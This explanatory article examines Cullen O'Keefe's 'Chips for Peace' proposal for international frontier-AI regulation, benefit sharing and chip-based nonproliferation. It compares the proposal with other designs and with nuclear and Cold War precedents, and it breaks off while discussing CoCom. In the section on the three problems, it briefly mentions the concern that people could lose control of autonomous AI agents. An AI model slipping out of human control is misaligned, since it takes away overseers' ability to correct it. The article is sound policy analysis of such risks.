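# Chips for Peace: Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for an international AI agreement

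## What Chips for Peace proposes

Chips for Peace is a proposed international agreement on artificial intelligence. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), set it out in an essay of the same name that appeared in the online publication Lawfare on 10 July 2024. Member states would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise gain little, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting the agreement. Their leverage would come from advanced computer chips, whose supply the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia largely control.

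The agreement would cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers train these systems with very large amounts of computing power, or "compute", by linking thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Most AI uses far less compute, and O'Keefe would leave it to each country's laws.

O'Keefe worked on law and policy at OpenAI before moving to the institute, where he is now Managing Director of Research, according to LawAI's profile *Cullen O'Keefe*. In a Lawfare podcast later that month, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja's *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024), he said that the essay "largely pieces together a collection of ideas" already in circulation.

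O'Keefe proposes a regulatory agreement under which companies would go on building AI, subject to conditions that governments set and check. Chips for Peace doesn't include a joint development project, whereas some other proposals would have governments build AI together. For example, Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian development effort.

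### The nuclear model

Chips for Peace takes its name from *Atoms for Peace*, a speech President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He said that the knowledge behind nuclear weapons would spread to other countries, possibly to all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and allot it for use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. Eisenhower asked for little in return. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without worldwide inspection, which the Soviet Union had rejected in 1946 as a threat to its sovereignty.

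The conditions came afterwards. In August 1954, the United States rewrote its Atomic Energy Act so that American firms could export nuclear technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it, as the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* recounts. Washington then usually required recipients to keep records of their nuclear material, allow inspections and eventually accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. Under the IAEA's statute, a state that wants help with a nuclear project must pledge not to use that help for any military purpose, and it must admit inspectors. If the state breaks its pledge and doesn't correct the violation, the agency's board can stop the assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment.

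O'Keefe borrows this exchange of technology for limits and inspection, although the exchange had a mixed record. He also shares one of its original motives, which was to counter a rival's offers of aid. American officials in the 1950s feared that Moscow would be the first to offer nuclear help to developing countries, and O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to compete with Chinese technological aid that comes with fewer conditions.

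### Three problems, three commitments

O'Keefe started from the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or accident. His main example of misuse was biological weapons. In 2024, AI models offered little help with these. When researchers at the RAND Corporation tried to plan a simulated attack with them, the answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than a web search. O'Keefe worried about later models that could help an attacker solve practical laboratory problems. As for accidents, he worried that people might lose control of AI agents, which are systems that pursue complicated goals with little supervision.

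O'Keefe's next concern is that the gains from AI will be unequal. Training a frontier model is expensive but running another copy is cheap, which favours whoever builds one first. A model that is good at programming can also help its developer build the next one. Leading countries could therefore keep most of the wealth while workers elsewhere lose income.

States also have reason to coordinate. A government with strict rules may lose investment and talent to one with lax rules, and a catastrophe that begins in the lax country could spread to others.

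Chips for Peace addresses the risk of catastrophe with safety regulation, unequal gains with benefit sharing, and the coordination problem with nonproliferation. The last pairing only partly fits, because nonproliferation deals with states outside the agreement, while members solve the coordination problem among themselves by adopting the same rules. O'Keefe told Frazier and colleagues that harmonising domestic safety regulation is "the main idea". The commitments also depend on one another, since benefit sharing compensates states for accepting regulation and restriction, and nonproliferation keeps outsiders from making those sacrifices pointless.

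Chips for Peace would have each member require any frontier system that a company develops or deploys in the member's jurisdiction to meet common safety standards, narrowly focused on global catastrophic risks. O'Keefe suggests starting with tests for specific dangerous capabilities before a model's release. National policy alone would govern models without these capabilities. The common standards would determine whether and how developers may release models that have them. O'Keefe expects basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough in many cases, and the rest to need tighter restrictions.

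Regulators would monitor large compute providers and the companies that use the most cloud computing to learn who should be testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) is a more detailed plan along similar lines, which Haydn Belfield wrote in September 2024. It puts the threshold for extra scrutiny that was then emerging at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, about five times his figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can apply a compute threshold early, whereas they often can't learn what a model can do until training is over. Acting early matters because someone could steal a finished model before it is tested for release. Belfield would have developers notify the government, and eventually submit a risk assessment, before they begin a frontier training run.

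O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open for a technical reason. Developers shape their models' behaviour largely by having it judged as good or bad. People can judge a paragraph of text, but they struggle to judge thousands of lines of code that may hide a flaw. Negotiators could therefore agree on which capabilities to test for long before anyone knows what makes a dangerous model safe to release.

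**Benefit sharing.** The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South. O'Keefe lists several forms from which recipients could choose:

- subsidised access to frontier models already in use
- help in adapting models to local needs
- dedicated computing capacity for running models (known as inference capacity)
- building up domestic expertise and institutions
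- cash

In the podcast, O'Keefe pointed out that the data centres that run models can be much smaller than those that train them, so donors could build them in recipient countries. Technical help might mean making a model work well in the national language. He is unsure what the right mix of help would be. He wants the recipients to lead in defining it and to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning.

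These forms of benefit carry different risks for the donors. O'Keefe warns that a state might take its share and then defect, keeping the chips and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model). A developer can quickly switch off subsidised access, but nobody can do that to a data centre in another country unless its chips allow it. The benefits that give a recipient the most independence are therefore the hardest to make safe against defection, and O'Keefe says the scheme's viability may depend on designing benefits that provide both independence and safety.

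**Nonproliferation.** Members would coordinate to keep non-members from building, buying or stealing high-risk systems, starting with security requirements for anyone who holds frontier model weights. Belfield cites a RAND security scale from SL1 to SL5. SL3 would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the top levels are meant to stop hostile states. When he wrote, no company had reached SL3.

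O'Keefe also mentions a more speculative option, on-chip mechanisms that could prevent certain uses after export. Belfield describes a related idea in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work.

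The most familiar tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. The United States and several allies already restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines in 2024. O'Keefe would extend such controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of high-risk models. He would also give the weaker allies procedures to check unilateral moves by the stronger ones. At first, he writes, Chips for Peace could look much like CoCom, the committee through which Western allies restricted technology sales to communist states during the Cold War. Soon after O'Keefe's proposal, the Biden administration, in its last days, published the "AI diffusion rule". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule covered both advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights in every country. It sorted countries into three groups,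 with almost no restrictions on close US allies.

### Why the scheme rests on chips

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy easily once it is published. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which O'Keefe co-wrote, notes that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can deny others access to them and inspectors can count them. The clusters that train frontier models are also hard to hide because they use so much power and need such large buildings.

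Few companies can make advanced AI chips. In 2024 the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricated about 90 percent of them, and it depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies together accounted for more than 90 percent of the total value of the chip supply chain. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. It is unclear how long the allies' lead can last. O'Keefe noted in the podcast that China had already made more progress with older equipment than many observers expected.

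Chip controls work best at the training stage. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a trained model might run on a few dozen chips, far too few to track. A thief who has the weights can run the model without a giant data centre, so O'Keefe pairs export controls with security for weights.

The comparison with uranium does not hold for civilian use. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that people have an everyday interest in computing that they don't have in fissile material. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls for similar reasons.

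### Administration and enforcement

O'Keefe proposes that members negotiate standards, which a central intergovernmental organisation would issue and each member would write into its own law. He does not propose a world regulator, because he thinks states would guard their sovereignty over their AI industries too jealously to accept one. He cites as models the IAEA's safety standards and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering.

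Since the standards would not bind companies directly, the agreement depends heavily on catching members that fail to apply them. Experts from the central organisation would carry out inspections or evaluations, and members would review one another. The most influential states would also use their own intelligence services, law enforcement and diplomacy, as they often do, without saying so, in other regimes. A member that still did not comply would risk being expelled and so losing access to frontier hardware and software. Belfield would restrict chips earlier, by letting a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation.

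A hypothetical middle-income country with two large data centres and no frontier developer joins the agreement. Its parliament enacts the common standards, and its regulator starts collecting reports on who rents large blocks of computing power. In return, the country receives subsidised access to foreign models, a small data centre for running them and engineers to adapt them to its main language, and it can keep importing advanced chips. Inspectors and officials from other members visit and find no serious problems.

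A few years later a local company, with quiet encouragement from the government, trains a large model and skips the tests. Another member's intelligence service notices that one data centre's electricity use does not match the reports. The organisation asks the government to correct the lapse and diplomats press it privately, but the government refuses. The other members then expel the country. O'Keefe gives no voting rule for this, but in the IAEA, suspending a persistent violator takes a two-thirds majority. Chip deliveries stop, foreign cloud companies close the country's accounts and developers cut off access to their models. However, the untested model and the chips already in the country's data centres keep working.

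On-chip mechanisms might one day close that gap, but O'Keefe says nobody knows how well they would withstand a well-resourced adversary. He also says it is unclear whether states can monitor and enforce such an agreement without drawbacks that they and their citizens would reject. One drawback is a loss of privacy. Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are on it, so its owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a domestic regulator and an international verification body need substantially different things from hardware controls. Chips for Peace would have to meet both sets of needs, because national regulators would monitor companies and the central organisation would monitor the regulators.

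The proposal also assumes that private companies do most frontier development and that governments regulate them in good faith. O'Keefe doubts that these assumptions will hold if governments come to see AI as vital to national security, because they may then regulate their leading companies leniently or build frontier systems themselves.

Funding is also unsettled. O'Keefe expects Chips for Peace to need a sizable budget, and multilateral arms control bodies have long been short of money. The IAEA's statute divides administrative expenses, including much of the cost of inspection, among members on a fixed scale, but O'Keefe offers no formula for sharing the cost of inspections or of the benefits that richer members would owe the rest.

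## Arguments over whether states would join and comply

Chips for Peace depends on states wanting to join and then preferring compliance to cheating. Nobody has tried the bargain, so the debate over whether they would is about incentives.

Much of the debate concerns similar ideas rather than O'Keefe's proposal. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment by a Harvard law student, is about Chips for Peace throughout. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) discuss it in one passage of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a long report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They also thank O'Keefe for his help. Belfield cites it in a list of earlier discussions of an IAEA for AI. Some critics of benefit sharing don't mention Chips for Peace, so applying their points to it takes some interpretation.

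### Staying, leaving and what a state can keep

O'Keefe argues that benefits compensate members for the burdens of regulation and nonproliferation. Even a state without a frontier developer has to enforce rules, admit inspectors and turn away companies looking for lax laws if it joins. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all states may gain from common standards but each has a reason to ignore them. Some may stay out because they fear membership would hold back their own AI industry.

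The burden depends on how many systems the rules cover. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. The lowest threshold is close to Belfield's figure for GPT-2, a 2019 model. O'Keefe's narrow focus on frontier systems with dangerous capabilities should keep the burden low for most members, which makes the agreement easier to accept.

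A member might leave even if membership burdens it little. O'Keefe fears that members could defect with shared assets, and a made-up example shows when they would benefit from doing so. Suppose a member gains 10 a year from the agreement and bears burdens of 4, so staying is worth 6. If it leaves, it escapes the burdens and keeps a share *k* of the benefits, worth 10*k*, so it does better by leaving if *k* exceeds 0.6. If exclusion also sets the state back by 2 a year, leaving is worth 10*k* − 2, and the threshold rises to 0.8. With a penalty of 4, equal to the burdens of membership, the state would gain nothing by leaving even if it kept all the benefits.

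The value of *k* varies widely between benefits. It is close to 0 for subsidised access to a model on a foreign server, and it starts high for a data centre in the recipient's territory. Model weights are even worse for the donor, because the donor cannot recall a copied file. The departing state would still miss later versions and need chips to run the one it has.

A state that leaves gains less each year, which helps the donors. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. In the example, suppose *k* is 0.9 in the first year after leaving, 0.6 in the second, 0.3 in the third and nothing after that. Over three years the state collects 18, the same as it would have earned by staying. With the exclusion penalty of 2 a year, it collects 12. A government that plans ten years ahead should therefore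 stay, but one that wants a powerful system quickly might not. The example also covers only the state's own gains and losses, but a single year of unregulated use could be enough to cause the kind of catastrophe that O'Keefe wants to prevent.

Hardware could lower *k* for data centres. Belfield describes a chip with a co-processor that needs a regularly renewed cryptographic certificate, without which the chip slows down or stops. If this mechanism resisted tampering, donors could share data centres almost as safely as they share online access, but the recipient would then own machines that foreigners could switch off.

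### Which benefits to share

Subsidised AI tools for hospitals would hardly change the balance of power between donor and recipient, but giving the recipient the unrestricted weights of a leading model or a veto over that model's release would change it. Handing over weights or a veto is power sharing rather than benefit sharing. The line between the two is blurry, since a very large payment that the donor can't take back also shifts power.

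What states would want in return for joining depends on how advanced their AI programmes are. A country with no frontier programme might accept safety rules in return for cheap access and technical help. A country with a serious programme would lose both the programme and its bargaining power, so it would probably want a share of control. O'Keefe's list of benefits, which runs from subsidised access to cash, suits the first sort of country much better. Large payments for restraint could even encourage a state to speed up its AI programme so that it has more to trade away.

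Dennis and colleagues sort the options by whether donors would share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns.

**Resources** include compute, data, training methods and skilled people. They give recipients the most independence, because local developers can build systems for local languages, farming or health problems. But each resource is of little use without the others, as when a country has new chips and no engineers. Engineers often leave, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Shared compute could also help someone build a dangerous system. According to the GovAI report, subsidised cloud computing has advantages over donated hardware, since the provider can adjust or withdraw it.

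**Access** to an existing model spares recipients the cost of developing their own, and the provider can monitor how people use it. But in January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income per person in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. Lower prices for poorer countries might make subscriptions more affordable there, but users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the discount.

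**Money** is the most flexible, since recipients can spend it on things unrelated to AI, but it is difficult to get anyone to pay. O'Keefe and others proposed a "Windfall Clause" in 2019, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies have much incentive to share profits on a large scale. OpenAI had capped investors' returns, but by the time of the GovAI report it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid instead, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

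Money and online access therefore look best if the main worry is defection. A donor can stop future payments as easily as it can close an account, and neither money nor access directly gives the recipient weights or chips. Resources look best if the aim is to make recipients less dependent. Sharing technology with a state that might compete at the frontier carries another risk. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a smaller gap leads the lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing the winnings could instead discourage a race, because the loser would also benefit.

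### Whether recipients can trust the donors

Making benefits revocable protects the donor if a recipient defects, but leaves recipients exposed to defection by the donor. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the donor withdrew them. A donor could also wait until hospitals and ministries relied on its models, then threaten to cut off access unless the government changed an unrelated policy.

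If the benefits in the illustrative example arrive only with probability *p*, joining is worth 10*p* − 4 on average. The state should join when *p* exceeds 0.4 if staying out is worth nothing, but *p* has to exceed 0.7 if a rival power offers unconditional aid worth 3. Competition from China therefore requires the United States to make its offer more believable as well as more generous. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, O'Keefe mentioned a saying that a visit from China brings a hospital and a visit from the United States brings a lecture.

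Other governments will judge American promises partly by whether the United States has kept earlier ones. A ratified treaty would make these promises more credible, as would small steps that either side can reverse, or deposits, held by a neutral party, that a state would lose if it broke the agreement. These measures work only as long as breaking a promise has serious consequences. If advanced AI gave the United States an overwhelming economic and military lead, it might be able to abandon the agreement without facing any. States that foresee this may refuse a deal they would otherwise want.

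The risk that a donor stops contributing is a larger gap in O'Keefe's case than the risk that a recipient leaves with some chips. He discusses defection by recipients at some length and proposes expelling those that defect. He offers much less protection against defection by donors: recipients would help design the commitments, and there would be procedures to check the stronger members.

### The charge of neocolonialism

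Frazier raised the moral objection with O'Keefe that limiting which countries can have high-risk AI could amount to "technology neocolonialism", with the United States asking everyone else to trust it with the technology and wait for a share of the benefits.

O'Keefe said he took this objection very seriously, which was why he put benefit sharing ahead of nonproliferation. He argued that the alternative is also unjust, because on the current path rich countries lead in AI and keep most of the gains while everyone bears the risk of a global catastrophe. Poorer countries may also be less able to protect themselves from one. He conceded that governments could use safety rules as an excuse for protectionism, so he wants the rules to cover only truly global risks and to come with generous benefits. He also thought it unrealistic, and possibly immoral, for the United States to impose the scheme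 without giving other countries a reason to cooperate.

Frazier had cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as an awkward precedent. It provides for sharing revenue from mining the international seabed, but no such mining had taken place and few people expected the sharing to happen. O'Keefe replied that countries have to divide up metal, whereas another copy of an AI model costs very little. That makes sharing cheaper, but it doesn't make a government more likely to keep its word. O'Keefe acknowledged that data centres and electricity would still be substantial costs.

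O'Keefe's reply is most convincing about who bears the risks. If a model could cause a pandemic, even a country with no say over its development has an interest in strict rules wherever the developer is. The reply is less convincing about who decides, because even if recipients took the lead in defining the benefits, the core states would still control the chips and could choose how much of the recipients' advice to accept.

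In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) doubt that benefit sharing changes such relationships. In global health, countries of the "Global Majority" (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America) have supplied genetic material for research but have usually not received the resulting products, including pandemic products, in exchange. The UN called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most poorer countries have gained little from it. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI to follow this pattern because the United States and China treat benefits as a way of winning allies. Middle powers can be an alternative source of foreign aid, but they have less AI to offer.

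Their criticism is aimed at benefit sharing in general, but it applies well to Chips for Peace because O'Keefe presents the scheme partly as an answer to Chinese aid. They suggest that recipients use their bargaining power. India, for example, is a huge market for American technology companies and could demand both access to frontier models and help in building its own. O'Keefe's promise to consult recipients would be more convincing if they had that kind of leverage.

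Dennis and colleagues describe a more direct form of coercion, in which a leading state restricts technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to lift the restriction for states that sign an agreement. If the benefits in the illustrative example were worth only 3 and the costs were still 4, joining would leave a state 1 worse off than it was before the restrictions. It would still join if staying out left it 2 worse off. A long list of members would therefore be poor evidence of whether the bargain is fair or how members would behave if they found another supplier of chips.

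### Why the leading states would take part

The states at the frontier would provide the benefits and would also have the most companies to regulate. The JOLT Digest comment questions what the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology with countries that might give nothing back, or might even use it against the United States and its allies. It argues that an early American offer would stop China from building its own coalition. The worry about sharing technology is somewhat overstated, because O'Keefe would let donors provide monitored access or cash rather than their best models. Dennis and colleagues add a commercial motive, since countries that adopt American systems may become long-term customers of American companies.

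The comment also addresses which states to invite. Admitting every state could mean sharing sensitive knowledge with adversaries. Excluded states might develop their own chips and form a rival bloc, which the comment compares to a new cold war. It recommends inviting countries that don't fully share American values but could become technologically independent. This makes sense as a way to protect the chip monopoly, but those countries would also be the most able to leave.

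Overall, the comment gives Chips for Peace "a strong chance of success" and expresses hope that the framework could lead to an international oversight body. Its main reason is that much of the world depends on American developers, cloud providers and chips. The United States could use that dependence to press others to join, but this doesn't show that it would accept the same limits on itself.

As O'Keefe admits, governments tempted to go easy on their leading companies may find it even harder to regulate their own AI programmes. An inspector can ask a private company for test results, but a defence ministry is likely to answer that its results are secret. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to be least willing to share when AI is most strategically important, which is also when the agreement would matter most.

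Expulsion is a weak threat against these states. A country that imports all its chips would lose a lot if expelled, but expelling the United States would cut the other members off from the largest developers and cloud providers. Belfield notes that US allies could withhold Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese chips from an American project that excluded them. He doubts they would go that far, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. The main constraints on the United States would therefore be diplomatic pressure and its own politics.

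### Two alternative designs

Belfield's plan consists of four institutions. Domestic regulators would oversee large training runs. An International AI Agency would set common standards, monitor compliance and promote benefit sharing. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), would make imports of the most advanced AI chips depend on the agency's approval. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would develop frontier AI in a joint project.

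The first three resemble Chips for Peace but tie access to chips more firmly to inspection. Because a country must comply before it can import, it has less chance to stockpile chips and then defect. The agreement would cover less than 1 percent of high-end chips, according to an estimate by Belfield, Sastry and colleagues, and a basic registry could start with reports from six companies. Belfield acknowledges that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits, and that critics could call the divide between permitted and excluded states unfair. He replies that export controls already exist, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way to regain access. This reply is reasonable for China but weaker for countries that could otherwise buy the chips.

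The joint project goes well beyond O'Keefe's plan. It would share costs that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and let allies see what the American government was building. But it would remove much of the competition between developers, and its members would not have equal votes. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, though allies could object or withdraw. He ranks the joint project as less feasible than private development or a purely national project.

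The philosopher William MacAskill would give the allies more formal power. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

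The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need at least five other founders to pass one.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project, though the draft treaty allows training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the organisation approves them and can check that the resulting system won't meaningfully automate AI research. Non-members that respect the limit would receive cheap access to models, a share of the equity and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that exceed the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

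MacAskill's main addition is protection against defection by the strongest member. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would be needed to unlock them. Chips for Peace has no comparable safeguards. The equity share would also give poorer countries a claim on profits that doesn't depend on yearly aid budgets, although a donor that ignored the treaty could ignore that claim too.

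The drawback of MacAskill's plan is that it would give a small group of rich countries a near-monopoly on the most powerful AI. He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. O'Keefe's plan would leave development to competing companies and rule-making to a wider membership. It requires less of states at the start but relies much more on the United States to regulate itself.

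## What nuclear governance and Cold War export controls show

Nobody has tried Chips for Peace, but governments have previously traded civilian technology for promises of restraint, sent inspectors to check those promises, and tried to keep strategic goods from a rival. These cases are evidence of how donors, recipients and great powers behave under such arrangements. They can't establish whether AI can be controlled as well as nuclear material, because that depends on the technology.

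### Atoms for Peace as a bargain

Nuclear exporters shared their technology first and tightened the conditions later. In 1974 India set off its first nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear sales. From 1978 the United States required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, before it would sell to them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992, almost forty years after Eisenhower's speech.

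Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but it is hard to know how much credit the NPT bargain deserves. In the usual account, countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would disarm. Historians writing for H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) find this too simple, because the United States and the Soviet Union also colluded to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Chips for Peace would probably begin without similar help from China.

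The assistance may even have spread weapons, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan.

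Four scholars responded the following year in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). Earlier research by one of them, Matthew Kroenig, had linked proliferation to a narrower kind of help, the transfer of bomb designs or of the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), a later study by Nicholas Miller, found little sign that nuclear power itself leads to weapons. Miller counted only countries that had a power reactor running or under construction, leaving out research reactors and agreements that produced no reactor. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements related to nuclear power but never begun to build a power reactor.

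Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, against 0.20 percent for the rest. These rates are based on about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. If only running reactors count, the rate is 0.17 percent for countries with reactors and 0.25 percent for the rest. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. Once Miller controlled for this, nuclear energy multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which he couldn't distinguish from no effect, while industrial capacity multiplied them by 7.24.

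Among countries that sought a bomb, those with energy programmes weren't much more likely to build one either. Four of the nine with programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. There are so few weapons programmes that one doubtful case can change the results a lot. Iran is such a case because its reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Dropping it from Miller's least favourable model raises the p-value (the chance of seeing so large a gap if there were no real effect) from 0.09 to 0.26. His results count against a large effect of nuclear energy, but they can't rule out a modest one.

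Miller suggests two reasons why the effect might be small. First, a public energy programme attracts spies and inspectors, so a government that wants a bomb may do better without one. Israel and North Korea both built reactors in secret. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor, but Iraq went on to acquire enrichment technology largely unnoticed. Second, an energy programme makes sanctions more damaging, because many countries rely on imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

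Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. Trained physicists keep their skills if the donor leaves, whereas a power station needs a steady supply of fuel. The benefits that O'Keefe would share differ in the same way. A country that relies on a foreign model or on regular deliveries of new chips has a lot to lose by defecting, but its engineers would keep their training. O'Keefe's list includes building up local expertise, which looks a lot like the help that Fuhrmann found risky.

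States that share a technology may not choose recipients with safety in mind. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann found that exporters gave nuclear help mainly for strategic reasons, and found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. The core states would face the same temptation to put strategy ahead of safety if they used AI benefits to win countries over from China.

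Many recipients thought they had received too little. The NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement have long complained at NPT conferences that exporters restrict it unduly. In the 1970s, for example, the United States opposed sales of enrichment or plutonium-extraction technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. It stopped some sales and got stricter safeguards on others. Miller counts this as a success for nonproliferation, but the buyers could reasonably see it as a change to the terms. Recipients also object that the IAEA's fund for technical aid depends on voluntary contributions, while its regular budget covers inspections.

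Chips for Peace could avoid the exporters' early mistake by setting conditions before sharing anything. The recipients' complaint would be harder to avoid, because AI changes quickly and donors would probably want to restrict things later that they had promised at the start.

### Inspection and punishment

The IAEA can inspect a country's facilities and withdraw its own help, but it has to leave sanctions to the UN Security Council and individual governments. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, by the policy researcher Akash Wasil (2024), describes what happened when countries broke the rules.

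An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions.

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The Trump administration objected that the deal was too generous, its inspections were too weak and it didn't cover ballistic missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Iran kept complying at first, as IAEA reports confirmed, then complied less as American sanctions grew harsher. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

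Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and let inspectors in, but the United States reimposed sanctions while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. A state deciding whether to join Chips for Peace would have good reason to remember this, because the benefits of joining would also depend on the US government.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection powers. Its inspectors can arrive at twelve hours' notice, and a member can't refuse them. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria from harsher measures.

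Three years later the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council and faced American sanctions. The OPCW found the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official inspection.

Inspection is still worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined but violated it with a secret programme that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed over 50,000 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. But inspectors need to know where to look, as the Iranian case shows, so O'Keefe is right to expect national intelligence services to do part of the work.

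Punishing violations is harder than inspecting for them because it requires more of powerful states. A government can agree to inspections in advance and leave them to technical staff, but each punishment means giving up trade or straining relations with a friendly state. Chips for Peace has an advantage here over the nuclear and chemical regimes, because the core states could stop chip deliveries without Security Council approval. Russia's veto would not have protected Syria from such a cutoff. This advantage would not help if a core state shielded an ally or abandoned the agreement, as the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

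Wasil concludes that compliance varies with politics, so an AI agreement should aim to gain time for safety research rather than last forever. The historical cases support this more modest goal better than they support permanent nonproliferation.

### What CoCom achieved

O'Keefe thinks Chips for Peace might at first resemble CoCom, whose members met regularly in Paris from 1949 to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists included computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom never had a treaty, because several governments wanted to play down their part in it.

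In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from CoCom for American export controls on China: control lists tend to grow, restricted goods still get through, and allies quarrel over enforcement.

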